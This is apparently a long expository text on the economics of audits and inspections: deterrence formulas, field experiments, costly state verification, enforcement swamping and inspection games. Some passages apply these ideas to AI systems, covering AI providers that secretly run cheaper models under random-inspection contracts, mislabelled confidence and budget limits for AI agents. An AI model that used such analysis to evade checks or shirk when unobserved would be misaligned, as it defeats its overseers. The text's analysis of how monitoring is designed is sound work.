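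### Audits that miss faults and accuse honest drafters

Suppose the clerk notices 60% of the cheating in the reports that she audits, and wrongly accuses the drafter in 5% of audits of honest work. Let a be this false-alarm rate. A drafter who cheats receives, on average,

g − p × d × (g + F).

A drafter who works receives −p × a × F, because an audit of honest work can still lead to the penalty. Working is the better choice when

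p > g / (d × (g + F) − a × F).

With the original gain and penalty, the critical rate is 50/(300 − 22.5), or 18%. Missed faults alone would raise it from 10% to 16.7%, and false alarms raise it further because they make honesty less rewarding.

When the penalty F is large, the critical rate is close to g/(F × (d − a)), where d − a is the gap between the chance of catching a cheat and the chance of accusing an honest drafter. If the clerk accused both equally often, no penalty could deter cheating, because the drafter would face the same risk either way.

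The next table applies the formula to larger penalties, with d at 60% and a at 5%, in a week when everyone works honestly on 1,000 reports.

| Penalty F | Critical audit rate | Cost of audits | False accusations | Average penalty per honest report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $450 | 18.0% | $3,600 | 9 | $4.05 |
| $950 | 9.0% | $1,810 | 4.5 | $4.30 |
| $4,950 | 1.8% | $363 | 0.9 | $4.50 |
| $49,950 | 0.18% | $36 | 0.09 | $4.54 |

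Larger penalties reduce the number of false accusations because the office audits less, but they do not reduce what honest drafters pay as a group, which stays above $4 a report. With the largest penalty, about every 11 weeks an innocent drafter pays almost $50,000. A drafter who dislikes risk would much prefer the small penalties.

When audits are inaccurate, the office must commit to its penalties as well as to its audit rate. If deterrence works completely, nobody breaks the rules, so every accusation is false. An office that believed its policy worked this well would know it was punishing innocent people and would be tempted to forgive them all, but the threat of punishment depends on its not doing so.

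Suppose the office sends every accused report to an expert, who can settle any case correctly for $200. The clerk still catches 60% of cheats, but no honest drafter pays a penalty, so the critical audit rate falls to 16.7%. The office spends $3,333 on 167 audits and $1,667 on an average of 8.3 expert checks, or $5,000 in all. That is about $1,400 a week more than before, but it spares honest drafters $4,050 in penalties.

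The office can also change how readily the clerk raises an alarm. Avenhaus studied this choice in a model of arms-control treaties in which the authority always verifies. A more sensitive test detects more violations but also produces more false alarms. The authority announces the lowest false-alarm rate at which a state gains nothing by violating the treaty, and the state then always complies.

Avenhaus says that officials and political scientists often criticise analysts for assuming that a state might break a treaty it has ratified. He answers that showing compliance is the state's best choice requires working out what it would gain from a violation. Similarly, an office can calculate how much its drafters could gain by cheating without accusing them of anything.

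### What happened when researchers changed audit rates

*Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007) tested an announced audit rate on village road projects in Indonesia. A national programme gave each village a grant, typically about $8,800, to cover a dirt road with sand, rocks and gravel. An elected team of villagers bought the materials and hired the workers. The team could steal by inflating invoices or by billing the project for unpaid labour. Each project normally had about a 4% chance of an audit by the central government's audit agency.

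The experiment covered 608 villages in two provinces. After the villages had received their grants but before construction began, Olken randomly chose 283 of them to be told that the agency would certainly audit their project. He assigned whole subdistricts to the audits, because officials might otherwise have worried about auditors visiting a neighbouring village. The agency then carried out the audits as promised.

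A team of engineers measured theft independently of the auditors. They dug samples from the finished roads, surveyed local prices and asked villagers about wages to estimate what each road had cost, then compared this with what the village claimed to have spent. They also built test roads to find out how much material is normally lost during construction, so that they would not count this loss as theft.

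On average, 24% of reported spending was missing. Raising the audit probability from 4% to 100% reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, more than a quarter of what would otherwise have gone missing. That is about $700 for a typical grant. Olken's earlier working paper, also called *Monitoring Corruption*, concluded that the saving more than justified the cost of the audits.

Almost 20% of spending was still missing in the audited villages, although the simple model predicts that a certain audit with perfect detection would stop all theft. Olken points out that the auditors' findings mostly concerned procedures and seldom proved theft. Prosecutions of village officials were also rare, and the main punishment was that the auditors read their findings aloud at a public meeting. In the model's terms, p was 100%, but d and F were both low. Some theft may also have changed form,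 because project officials' relatives received more jobs on the audited roads.

Olken also tried to increase monitoring by the villagers. Inviting them to the meetings where officials accounted for their spending raised attendance by about 40% but had no measurable effect on missing spending overall. The invitations reduced missing wages but not missing materials, which made up most of the cost. Olken suggests that workers had a strong reason to check their own pay, while each villager could leave it to others to check the materials. Missing wages may also have been easier to detect, since a worker knows what he received but cannot easily tell how much gravel lies under a road.

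The trial compared only audit rates of 4% and 100%, so it cannot show whether a rate of 20% would have deterred as much theft. It also tested the announcement and the higher audit rate together, so an unannounced increase in audits might have had less effect.

In an experiment on over 40,000 Danish taxpayers, published by Henrik Kleven and colleagues in 2011, the tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The year after the audits, it sent some people in both groups letters that warned of an audit. Evasion was close to zero for income that employers, banks or others also reported, and substantial for income that only the taxpayer reported. Both the earlier audits and the letters increased self-reported income, and neither affected income reported by others. Much of the honesty of Danish taxpayers therefore seems to come from having little opportunity to cheat.

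Deterrence also depends on how an authority conducts its audits. *Tax Audits and Their Effects on Tax Compliance* (Beer, Erard and colleagues, 2025) compared face-to-face audits with cheaper postal audits. People generally reported much more honestly after a face-to-face audit, but postal audits sometimes made later reporting less honest. Taxpayers may learn from a postal audit how little the authority can see, which would lower the chance of detection they expect next time. An office that replaced careful checks with twice as many superficial ones could reduce deterrence in the same way.

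Some people comply even when nobody is watching. Daniel Nagin and colleagues (2002) studied call-centre fundraisers who earned more if they claimed more pledges. The company called back some of the supposed donors to catch false claims. For the experiment, it varied how many of the detected false claims it reported back, so that monitoring appeared weaker or stronger while the researchers could still measure the cheating. Many workers cheated more when monitoring seemed weak, as the economic model predicts, but a substantial share did not. Whether workers responded was related to how well they thought the company treated them.

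Suppose only 3% of drafters would ever cheat. An office that decides case by case never audits, because 3% is below the break-even rate of 4%, and it loses an average of $15 a report to cheating. Announcing an audit rate just above 10% stops the cheating and costs about $2 a report. This pays for itself if would-be cheats make up more than 2/500, or 0.4%, of drafters, because each audit deters cheating in many reports that the clerk never looks at.

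With the less accurate clerk, the audits cost $3.60 per report and false accusations cost honest drafters another $4.05. If the office counts both costs, the policy is worthwhile only if would-be cheats make up at least about 1.5% of its drafters. The required share is higher if the accusations drive honest drafters away.

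## How should audits depend on what the inspected party reports?

The audit rates the office announced applied to every report alike. But the content of a report can be a reason to audit it. Someone who reports a low income pays less tax, so a low report deserves more suspicion than a high one. Economists model this as costly state verification, in which one party knows a fact and reports it, and the other can verify the report only at a cost.

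Suppose that half of 1,000 taxpayers have a high income and half a low one. Someone with a high income who reports a low one saves $100 in tax, but if an audit catches them, they pay the $100 plus a $300 fine. The critical audit rate, g/(g + F), is therefore 100/400, or 25%. The tax authority announces that it will audit a quarter of the low reports (in practice slightly more) and none of the high ones. Nobody hides income, and the authority carries out 125 audits. Auditing a quarter of all returns would deter people equally well but would take 250 audits. The extra 125 would be useless because they would check high reports, and nobody gains by overstating their income.

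Audits should therefore target the reports that benefit the reporter. For taxes these are reports of low income, for insurance reports of large losses, and for welfare benefits claims of greater need. If the policy works, the tax authority awkwardly ends up auditing only honest people with low incomes.

### Why fixed audit rules lead to debt

In Townsend's model, an investor and the owner of a venture sign a contract that specifies, for every possible result, whether the investor checks the books and how much the owner pays. The owner then sees the result and announces whether the investor will check the books.

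The owner must owe the same payment for every result that is not checked. If he owed $80 after one unchecked result and $100 after another, he would always claim the one that costs $80. Results that lead to a check must cost him less than this fixed payment, or he would never report them. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract checks only the results below some cutoff. This makes it a debt contract, with a fixed repayment and an investigation if the borrower cannot pay. According to the literature survey in *Sorting the Good Guys from Bad* (Menichini and Simmons, 2008), Gale and Hellwig (1985) arrived at the same form.

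Suppose an investor puts $65 into a venture whose revenue is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $200, and checking the books costs her $20. She asks for $100 and checks only if the owner says he cannot pay, in which case she takes whatever revenue there is. Half the time, she receives $100. The other half of the time, revenue averages $50 and she keeps $30 after paying for the check, so she recovers $65 on average.

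If the contract gave the investor a share of the revenue, she would have to check every time, because the owner could always save money by reporting less. She would need 85% of the revenue to recover her $65 and the $20 cost of checking. The debt contract halves the expected cost of checking to $10, and the owner keeps the difference.

The same mathematics explains deductibles in insurance. The policyholder pays a fixed premium, bears small losses and files a claim only when a loss is large enough to justify the cost of verifying it.

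### Why random audits do better

A fixed rule checks every report below the cutoff. In the tax case, auditing all 500 low reports at $20 each costs $10,000, while auditing a quarter of them costs $2,500. In Townsend's model, if a check is certain, a false report is strictly worse than the truth, so the investor can check a little less often without tempting anyone to lie. Townsend saw this and acknowledged that it weakened his results about debt.

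Border and Sobel (1987) and Mookherjee and Png (1989) worked out the random rules in more detail. In Mookherjee and Png's model, where taxpayers dislike risk, the best rule also rewards people whose audits confirm what they reported. Such a reward can reduce the number of audits needed. Suppose people with unaudited low reports pay $10 more tax than before. Hiding income now saves $90, so the critical audit rate falls to 90/390, or 23%. If the authority also takes $33 off the original tax of each person whose low report is confirmed by an audit, honest people with low incomes pay the same on average as before.

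Larger rewards would reduce the audit rate further, but they would make an honest poor person's tax bill depend more on chance. Townsend noticed a related problem with punishments. If there is no limit on how painful the punishment for a false report can be, the check rate can be brought as close to zero as one likes, but at exactly zero nothing deters lying. No contract is then the best one, because any contract can be improved by lowering its check rate slightly.

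### Ranges of income and self-reported categories

Real incomes take more than two values. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) studies firms that report their profits to an authority with a limited budget. If a firm caught evading must pay four times the tax it evaded, auditing a quarter of reports is enough to deter evasion, as in the two-income case. When the gains from extending audits decline as profits rise, the authority audits a quarter of the reports below a cutoff and none above it.

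Suppose the cutoff is $80,000. A firm that earned $200,000 will report exactly $80,000 and escape tax on the rest. To prevent this, the authority would have to audit a quarter of all reports up to $200,000, most of them honest, and it doesn't have the budget to do that.

The authority may want a different cutoff for each type of firm, but it often learns the type from the firm itself. Suppose it audits ordinary firms that report profits below $80,000 and research firms that report less than $50,000. An ordinary firm can then avoid an audit by calling itself a research firm and reporting $50,000. To prevent this, the authority can verify that self-described research firms reporting between $50,000 and $80,000 really do research, which is cheaper than auditing their profits. In general, for every report below the highest cutoff, there must be a chance that the authority will check either the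 firm's profits or its type. Hämäläinen and colleagues warn that relying on unverified categories can be worse than ignoring the categories.

Information that does not come from the reporter avoids this problem. Menichini and Simmons consider a lender who can buy a public signal about a borrower, such as a credit rating. When the borrower reports low revenue, the lender always audits if the signal is good, but never audits and accepts the lower repayment if it is bad. The audits are then no longer random, although the lender may still decide at random whether to buy the signal. These results hold if the loan is worth making after either signal and the lender buys the signal after signing the contract.

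### What changes without commitment

If the authority in the tax example decides separately whether to audit each report, the inspection game applies again, but only to low reports. Suppose an audit costs $20 and the authority counts only the $100 of recovered tax as its gain, not the penalty. Auditing then pays only if at least 20% of low reports are false.

In equilibrium, 125 people with high incomes report low ones, as do the 500 people whose incomes really are low. The authority still audits a quarter of the low reports, and the tax it recovers just covers the cost of the audits. It loses $12,500 in total, compared with $2,500 when it can commit to an audit rate in advance.

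False low reports can go unaudited when most low reports are honest. If 900 of the 1,000 people have low incomes, only 10% of low reports are false even if the other 100 people all lie. An audit then recovers $10 on average and costs $20, so the authority never audits and loses $10,000 in tax. If it had committed to audits before people reported, it could have prevented this loss with 225 audits costing $4,500.

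Reinganum and Wilde (1986) and Khalil (1997) studied auditing without commitment. According to Menichini and Simmons, audits can remain random in that setting. But fixed audits become optimal again in a model by Krasa and Villamil (2000), in which the parties may renegotiate the contract only if everyone agrees. This may help explain why debt contracts are common even though random checks look cheaper in theory.

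### When the inspector cannot use payments

A funding agency cannot sensibly ask researchers to bid for a grant or fine them for exaggerating. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, 2014) studied how to allocate a single grant or similar good when every applicant wants it and only the applicants know how much benefit would come from giving it to them.

Suppose two applicants, Ann and Bob, each have a project. Each project's value to the agency is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, and checking a claim costs $8,000. If the agency never checks, both applicants claim $100,000, and the project it picks is worth $50,000 on average. If it always checks the higher claim, both tell the truth, because a false claim would fail the check. The better project is worth $66,700 on average, which leaves $58,700 after the check.

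The agency does better by favouring one applicant, in this case Ann. If Bob claims less than $40,000, Ann gets the grant without a check. Otherwise the agency checks the higher claim and, if it is true, gives the grant to the applicant who made it. Ann has no reason to lie because her claim cannot affect whether she gets the grant unchecked. Bob has no reason to exaggerate because he can win only by passing a check. This rule brings the agency $60,800 on average and requires a check 60% of the time.

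The threshold is $40,000 because the agency does equally well with or without a check when Bob's project is worth that much. Giving Ann the grant unchecked yields $50,000 on average, and so does checking the higher claim, after subtracting the cost of the check. Ben-Porath and colleagues prove that no mechanism does better than the best rule of this form. The agency should favour an applicant who is expensive to check, likely to have a good project, or relatively predictable.

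The checks on Bob are certain rather than random because he has nothing to lose by lying if his project is weak. The only punishment is not getting the grant, which he would not have got by telling the truth either.

*Commitment vs. Flexibility with Costly Verification* (Halac and Yared, 2016) models a manager who knows more than headquarters about what a project needs but wants to spend too much. When audits are cheap, the best rule lets the manager spend freely up to a limit, or request an audit and receive the amount headquarters considers right. When audits cost more, it can be better to audit only medium-sized requests. But headquarters must then tolerate overspending by managers with larger requests, and it may not be able to commit to that. If it cannot, the limit with an audit option is best whenever auditing is worthwhile at all. A company could use the same rule for an AI agent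 that buys computing time, by allowing it a fixed amount and reviewing any request for more.

The inspector may also need the better-informed party to find a good option. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) models an agent who sees the value of every option, proposes one and may lie about its value. Suppose a programmer has 100 possible repairs for a fault, one of which works and is worth $500, and testing a repair costs $20. Finding it by testing them one by one would take about 50 tests on average and cost $1,000, more than the repair is worth. If an AI agent knows which repair works and gains only from having its proposal accepted, the programmer can test that single proposal and gain $480.

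Searching without the agent can do arbitrarily badly compared with the best mechanism. Testing a proposal can too when tests are very expensive, because choosing blindly may then be better. But if consulting the agent is free, the better of two simple policies, testing a single proposal or ignoring the agent, guarantees at least a third of what the best mechanism achieves.

### Many claimants at once

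In *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, Das, Yu and Zhang (2026) study an agency facing many people who may claim benefits they are not entitled to. The agency announces an audit rate for each level of claim. If several patterns of claims would be stable under these rates, the agency plans for the one that is worst for it.

If each unit of money in their two-type example is $100, half the people are entitled to $100 and half to $200. A false claim for $200 costs the claimant $400 if an audit exposes it. Compared with telling the truth, lying gains the claimant $100 if there is no audit and loses $300 if there is one. These amounts are the same as in the tax case, so the critical audit rate is again 25%, but here the audits fall on high claims.

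Each audit costs $100. At a rate just above 25%, everyone is honest and the agency gains nearly $187.50 per person. At exactly 25%, people are indifferent between honesty and lying, and if they all claim $200, the agency gains only $25. Below 25%, they all lie. So no rate is exactly optimal, but Das and colleagues give a fast method for finding a rate as close to optimal as the agency likes.

Sometimes it costs an agency less to tolerate false claims than to prevent them. Suppose only 50 people in 1,000 are entitled to the lower amount. To deter them from claiming the higher amount, the agency would have to audit a quarter of the 950 honest high claims, which would cost $23,750. If it audits no one, the 50 false claims cost it $20,000, so it should pay every claim without auditing.

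These calculations assume that the agency pays for each audit and can carry out as many as its rule requires. With a fixed budget, more high claims reduce the chance of auditing each one. Suppose the agency can afford 200 audits for 1,000 people. If everyone is honest, there are 500 high claims, the audit rate is 40%, and lying is unprofitable. If everyone claims the higher amount, the rate falls to 20% and lying becomes profitable. Either situation can persist, and the agency cannot be sure which will occur.

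To rule out the bad outcome, the agency needs capacity for more than 250 audits, a quarter of the 1,000 people, even though it would need only slightly more than 125 if everyone were honest. With that capacity, it can announce an audit rule that depends on the claims it receives and leaves only the outcome it wants. If the agency instead pays per audit, such rules do no better than fixed audit rates, provided that penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. An office whose clerks can check only a limited number of reports a week is like the agency with a fixed budget, and a surge in AI-written reports can overwhelm an audit policy that worked before.

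Das and colleagues assume that the penalty is at least as large as the payment, that audits make no mistakes and that no single person can affect the overall pattern. They also give a method for an agency that does not know how many people are entitled to what. As the agency gains experience, its average loss compared with the best fixed rule shrinks towards zero.

Audit rates can also differ between kinds of claim, with more audits for claims that are cheaper to fake. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) describes a loan applicant who can either earn a credential or fake a figure. In the paper's example, scaled to dollars, a loan is worth $1,000 to the applicant, and being exposed as a cheat costs $1,000. The credential costs $600 to earn, while faking income costs $300 and faking assets costs $200. Exposure leaves the applicant $2,000 worse off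 than acceptance, so a 5% audit rate adds $100 to the expected cost of each fake. The applicant still fakes the assets, at a total expected cost of $300. Auditing assets at 20% and income at 15% raises the expected cost of either fake to $600, so faking is no cheaper than earning the credential.

### Stated confidence and test scores

An AI system's closest equivalent to an income report is a statement of how sure it is. Suppose a finished model marks 800 of the office's 1,000 reports as "sure" and 200 as "unsure", and random audits have shown error rates of 1% for the sure reports and 16% for the unsure ones. With a break-even rate of 4%, the office should check all the unsure reports and none of the sure ones. The checks cost $4,000 and the eight missed errors cost another $4,000, for a total of $8,000, compared with $20,000 for checking everything or checking nothing.

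The advice reverses if whoever supplies the label benefits from avoiding checks. A dishonest drafter who has skipped the work will mark the report "sure", just as a rich taxpayer claims to be poor. Under costly state verification, the office should then audit the sure reports to deter this. With the usual $50 gain and $450 penalty, it needs to audit slightly more than 80 of them, for about $1,600. It should still check the unsure reports, because they contain most of the honest errors. If it checked only one group, a dishonest drafter would learn to use the other label.

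A test score that takes little effort to obtain is closer to Menichini and Simmons's public signal, because the office measures it instead of asking the drafter for it. But this holds only if doing better work is the only way the drafter can influence the score. If the drafter can influence it in other ways, the score resembles the firm's self-reported category.

### A contract with a cheap signal and a costly inspection

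*Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to a buyer who pays an AI provider based on results. The provider secretly chooses which model to run, and better models cost it more. The buyer sees a cheap signal, such as the result of a few tests, then decides whether to pay for a closer inspection. The contract sets a payment for each result. Payments cannot be negative, so the buyer can withhold money but cannot fine the provider.

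In their simplest example, the cheap signal looks the same for both models, and only an inspection can distinguish them. The good model costs the provider $100 to run and is worth $200 to the buyer, while the bad model costs nothing and is worth nothing. If the buyer always inspects, it must pay the provider $100 for good work and another $100 for each inspection, so it gains nothing.

Now let the buyer commit to inspecting at random, and pay only when an inspection finds good work:

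| Inspection rate | Payment after a good inspection | Average payment | Average inspection cost | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 | $100 | $100 | $0 |
| 50% | $200 | $100 | $50 | $50 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $100 | $10 | $90 |
| 1% | $10,000 | $100 | $1 | $99 |

The buyer can get as close to a gain of $100 as it likes by inspecting less and paying a larger bonus. But if it never inspects, the payment cannot depend on quality, so the provider runs the bad model and the gain drops to zero. No contract is therefore optimal, because the buyer could always gain more by inspecting slightly less. This is Becker's argument for rare audits and large fines, with a bonus in place of the fine, and it is just as impractical. A provider would have to do good work 100 times, on average, to receive one payment of $10,000, and would have to trust the buyer to carry out the lottery and pay.

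Saig and colleagues show that either of two restrictions restores an optimal contract. Under the first, the buyer cannot commit to an inspection rate, so it must be indifferent between inspecting and not inspecting, which ties the payments to the cost of inspection. Under the second, an inspection can only reduce the payment.

Random inspection can still help under the second restriction. Suppose good work is worth $1,000, costs the provider $100, and takes $400 to inspect. Always inspecting leaves the buyer $500. If the buyer instead offers $200, inspects half the time, and pays nothing when it finds bad work, the provider expects to earn $100 from either model. If the provider then chooses the good model, as economic analyses of this kind usually assume, the buyer keeps $600 on average. But in the original example, this restriction brings the buyer's gain back to zero.

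Saig and colleagues also used published test results to calculate contracts without random inspection. In one case, the cheap signal was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and the inspection was a comparison with a reference answer. The best contract inspected only short answers, and paid $0.47 for those that beat the reference and $0.03 for long answers. Its gain was $1.00 per answer, 14% more than that of the best contract whose inspections did not depend on the signal.

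The provider in this calculation could choose only among three OpenAI models, all now old. It could not shorten its answers to qualify for the higher payment, which a real provider would surely try. The figure therefore measures the value of an easily obtained signal before providers start manipulating it.

The other case used results from SWE-bench, a set of real programming faults. The buyer ran two tests and could then pay for eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract had the buyer run the other eight only if the first two both succeeded. At higher prices, the buyer ran them only if both failed, and eventually not at all. Inspecting after failure probably saves money because the best model seldom fails both tests, so the buyer seldom has to pay for more.

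### When a false report costs the reporter nothing

All the random rules in this section require that the reporter has something to lose. As the penalty in the tax case shrinks, the authority has to audit more of the low reports:

| Penalty F | Share of low reports to audit | Audits when 500 people have low incomes |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 25% | 125 |
| $100 | 50% | 250 |
| $25 | 80% | 400 |
| $0 | 100% | 500 |

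Without a penalty, someone caught hiding income is no worse off than an honest person, so any chance of escaping an audit makes hiding income worthwhile. The authority therefore has to audit every low report, as under Townsend's fixed rule. If it cannot afford that, it must tax everyone the same amount whatever they report, because in Townsend's model everyone who isn't audited pays the same.

A bonus can replace a penalty, as in the contract with the AI provider, but only if someone can receive it. A finished model has nothing to gain or lose, so no audit rate will make its "sure" labels more reliable. The office can only measure how often they are wrong.

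## How should a fixed number of inspections be spread over targets and over time?

An office with a fixed staff cannot add audits whenever its rule requires more. *Preventing crime waves* (Bond and Hagerty, 2009) treats this as the normal situation, because enforcement depends on trained people, whom tax authorities and police forces cannot hire at short notice.

With a fixed number of inspections, as in Das and colleagues' benefits agency, each violator is safer when there are many others. *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009) gives the example of a teacher, Ms. Jones. In a quiet class, she has time to deal with a boy who throws a spitball, and the other children learn from it. In an unruly class, she is busy breaking up a fight, and the children learn that they can do almost anything.

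### Enforcement swamping

Suppose every report a drafter fakes leads to a customer complaint, and honest reports lead to none. Investigating a complaint always exposes the cheat, but the office can investigate only 60 complaints a week. With the usual $50 gain and $450 penalty, cheating loses money on average when the chance of an investigation exceeds 10%.

| Faked reports per week | Chance of an investigation | Average result of cheating |
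|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | −$450 |
| 300 | 20% | −$50 |
| 600 | 10% | $0 |
| 1,000 | 6% | +$20 |

Below 600 faked reports a week, cheating loses money and dies out. Above 600, it is profitable and spreads until drafters fake all 1,000 reports. The same office with the same drafters can therefore settle into a state with no faking or one where every report is faked, a situation known as enforcement swamping. The office penalises 60 drafters a week in the second state without deterring any, and investigates nobody in the first.

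To escape the bad state, the office needs more than 100 investigations a week until faked reports fall below 600, after which its usual 60 are enough. It needs less extra capacity if it acts early, since reversing the trend takes 71 investigations a week at 700 faked reports and 91 at 900. *Targeted Enforcement against Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products* (Kulick, Prieger and Kleiman, 2016) similarly concludes that when a policy change makes illicit tobacco trade more profitable, enforcement has more effect before the market has grown than afterwards.

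Swamping can happen with only two offenders. In Bond and Hagerty's model, an authority watches two people, can investigate only one, and picks whoever looks more suspicious. Suppose the penalty is $1,000 and the authority picks a lone offender 80% of the time. If both people offend, each has a 50% chance of being investigated. Offending is worthwhile for a gain above $800 if the other person is honest, but for a gain above $500 if the other person offends too. For any gain in between, each person does best by doing what the other does, so either both stay honest or both keep offending.

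This affects the argument about marginal deterrence, the use of lighter penalties for lesser offences. Bond and Hagerty find that during a crime wave, some reduction in the penalty for a moderate offence is always beneficial on balance. When crime is low, the same reduction often does more harm than good because it tempts people who would otherwise obey. They also find that additional enforcement resources can make crime worse.

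### When to concentrate audits

Without complaints, the office must rely on random audits. Suppose it can audit only 50 of 1,000 reports each week. If it spreads the audits evenly, each report has a 5% chance of being audited, cheating gains a drafter $25 on average, and everyone cheats. The office loses $475,000 to the 950 undetected fakes. If it instead announces that it will audit only one half of the reports, the audit rate in that half rises to 10%. (In practice it would choose slightly under half, to push the rate just above 10%.) Drafters then do that half honestly and fake the rest, and the loss falls to $250,000.

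The economist Edward Lazear made this argument in 2006 about speeding and school exams. If a few police officers patrol in secret, the risk of being caught is too low on every road to deter anyone, so everyone speeds. Announcing where the officers are at least slows the traffic there. Secrecy works better if the risk is high enough to deter drivers on every road. Similarly, pupils who find learning hard may study only if they know what the exam will cover.

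Jan Eeckhout, Nicola Persico and Petra Todd (2010) used the same reasoning to explain police crackdowns, in which officers check some places or periods heavily and largely ignore others. In their theory, the chosen places need not be worse than the rest. They found support for it in Belgian data on speed checks and used the model to estimate how much additional checks would reduce speeding.

An office that can audit 10% of reports should still pick them at random after they arrive, but one that can audit only 5% has to announce beforehand which half of the reports it will pick from.

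Spreading audits evenly is better when a low audit rate deters most people. Suppose 80% of drafters would gain only $20 by cheating and the others $50. A rate of 4.3% deters the first group, so auditing 5% of all reports makes 80% of them honest, while auditing 10% of the reports in one half and none in the other makes only 50% honest. Spreading is also better if people can avoid the crackdown. If the office audits only Monday's reports and drafters can choose when to submit, those who want to cheat will submit on another day.

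An announcement has no effect on a finished AI model, so there the office should concentrate checks only where errors are more common or do more damage. (A model under training cannot react to an announcement either, though the choice of what to audit may still affect what it learns.)

Concentration can achieve much more when complaints reveal violations. Suppose the 1,000 reports come from ten teams of equal size, and the office can investigate 11 complaints a week. It puts the teams in order and announces that it will investigate complaints about earlier teams first. Even if the first team fakes all 100 of its reports, each fake has an 11% chance of being investigated, so the team stops. The office can then use all 11 investigations on the second team, which stops too, and so on through the tenth. Without an order of priority, the office would need more than 100 investigations a week to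 rule out the bad state.

This is an idealised case of what Kulick and colleagues call dynamic concentration. It works because a team that behaves uses no investigation capacity. If 1% of honest reports also caused complaints, the first nine teams would use nine of the 11 investigations and the tenth could cheat safely. Ordinary random audits lack this advantage because the office has to keep auditing honest teams to deter them from cheating.

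### Auditing past violators more often

An inspector can also concentrate on people with a bad record. Winston Harrington (1988) wanted to explain why American firms mostly obeyed pollution rules although inspections were rare and fines were small. He proposed a scheme with two groups, which the office could apply as follows:

1. Every drafter starts in a trusted group, where the office audits 2% of reports.
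2. A drafter whom it catches cheating pays the $450 penalty and moves to a watch list, where it audits 8%.
3. After each clean audit on the watch list, the drafter has a 25% chance of returning to the trusted group.
4. A drafter whom it catches on the watch list pays the penalty again and stays there.

A trusted drafter earns $40 a report on average by cheating, so he cheats, and the office takes 50 reports on average to catch him and move him to the watch list. If he keeps cheating there, he earns $10 a report and never leaves the list. If he works honestly, he earns nothing extra for 50 reports on average, then returns to the trusted group and makes another $2,000 by cheating over the next 50. That averages $20 a report over the whole cycle, so a patient drafter works honestly while he is on the list.

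Drafters therefore do half of all reports honestly. The office audits 5% of reports on average, a rate that would deter nobody if it applied equally to everyone. The watch list's 8% rate is also below the 10% that deterrence normally requires, but the hope of regaining trust gives drafters on the list enough extra reason to be honest. Harrington called this effect enforcement leverage.

Permanently splitting the reports into two halves and auditing one half at a 10% rate would also make half of all reports honest. Harrington's scheme can do better. If the office audits trusted drafters at 1% and the others at 7.5%, and one clean audit in 11 restores trust, drafters do about 59% of reports honestly and the office audits slightly less than 5% of them. If the office audited trusted drafters ever more rarely and also restored trust ever more rarely, it could approach 71% honest reports with the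 same budget, provided that drafters are willing to wait through very long cycles.

Under this scheme, the office tolerates cheating by every drafter it trusts, so the scheme suits an office with too few inspections to deter all cheating. A drafter who is about to leave the job has no reason to earn back trust, and a drafter on the watch list can escape it immediately by opening a new account under another name. False alarms put honest drafters on the list. To set the rates, the office also needs a fairly good idea of how much drafters gain by cheating. Timothy Cason and Lata Gangadharan tested a scheme of this kind in the laboratory in 2006 and found that people's compliance changed less sharply with the incentives than the theory predicts.

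The factory switching rules also increase inspection after failures, but they do so because failures are evidence of lower quality. They therefore make sense even for a supplier that cannot improve. Leverage requires someone who wants to regain trust, such as a company that sells AI output.

After someone passes an audit, it can be best not to audit them again for a while. In *Optimal Auditing and Insurance in a Dynamic Model of Tax Compliance*, Ravikumar and Zhang (2011) study taxpayers who start with a low income and switch permanently to a high one at a random time, which they can hide. Without audits, the authority can discourage hiding only by treating people worse the longer they report a low income. This also hurts the honest poor, and the harm grows with time. When an audit confirms that someone's income is low, the authority can undo the harm and start again.

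An audit therefore becomes more valuable as time passes since the last one, while its cost stays the same. Under the best policy, the authority guarantees the taxpayer an audit-free period, then audits at random until an audit confirms the low income, then starts again with a new audit-free period. Audits are less frequent if they cost more or if the two incomes are closer together. The guarantee is fairly safe because high income is permanent in the model, so a later audit can still expose someone who has been hiding it. A drafter who cheats on one report at a time could exploit the whole audit-free period.

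### A few inspections over many periods

In Dresher's arms-control game, an inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to inspect. The inspectee wants to commit one violation and can see each inspection as it happens. The inspectee's payoff is 1 for a successful violation, -1 for being caught, and 0 for obeying throughout. The inspector's payoff is the negative of the inspectee's.

Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, and the inspector uses it in the first period with probability p. If the inspectee violates at once, he gets −1 with probability p and +1 otherwise, or 1 − 2p on average. If he waits, an inspection in the first period leaves him free to violate in the second, which is worth 1. If no inspection takes place, the inspector still has one for the second period, so he obeys and gets 0. Waiting is therefore worth p on average. The two options are equal when

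1 − 2p = p, so p = 1/3.

The inspectee also violates in the first period with probability 1/3, by the same reasoning applied to the inspector's choice, and his expected payoff is 1/3. An inspector who chose between the periods by tossing a coin would do worse, because the inspectee could wait until the second period and expect 1/2. The inspector does better to save the inspection more often than not, because it deters violations only while it is unused.

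von Stengel gives the solution for any number of periods n and inspections m, when a caught violator loses b times what a successful violation would have brought. For a single intended violation, the game is worth

C(n − 1, m) / [C(n, 0) × b^m + C(n, 1) × b^(m−1) + … + C(n, m)]

to the violator, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n. With ten periods and b = 1, the results are:

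| Inspections | Chance of inspecting in the first period | Value to the violator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 0.82 |
| 3 | 26% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 40% | 0.20 |
| 7 | 48% | 0.04 |

When caught violators are penalized, the chance of an early inspection is lower than the ratio of inspections to periods, because the inspector saves some inspections for later. A heavier penalty lowers the chance further. In the two-period game, the chance p of inspecting in the first period is 1/(2 + b), so with the office's $450 penalty and $50 gain (b = 9), the inspector waits for the second period 10 times out of 11. If a caught violator only has to stop (b = 0), every period is equally likely to get the inspection.

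Von Stengel's version also allows several violations with different rewards. A thief of nuclear material, for example, may gain most from the last theft, which completes a bomb. The inspector cannot know what happened in periods without an inspection, so a schedule that depended on past thefts would be little use. Von Stengel proves that the best schedule is independent of past violations if the penalty is proportional to the reward at stake, but not otherwise.

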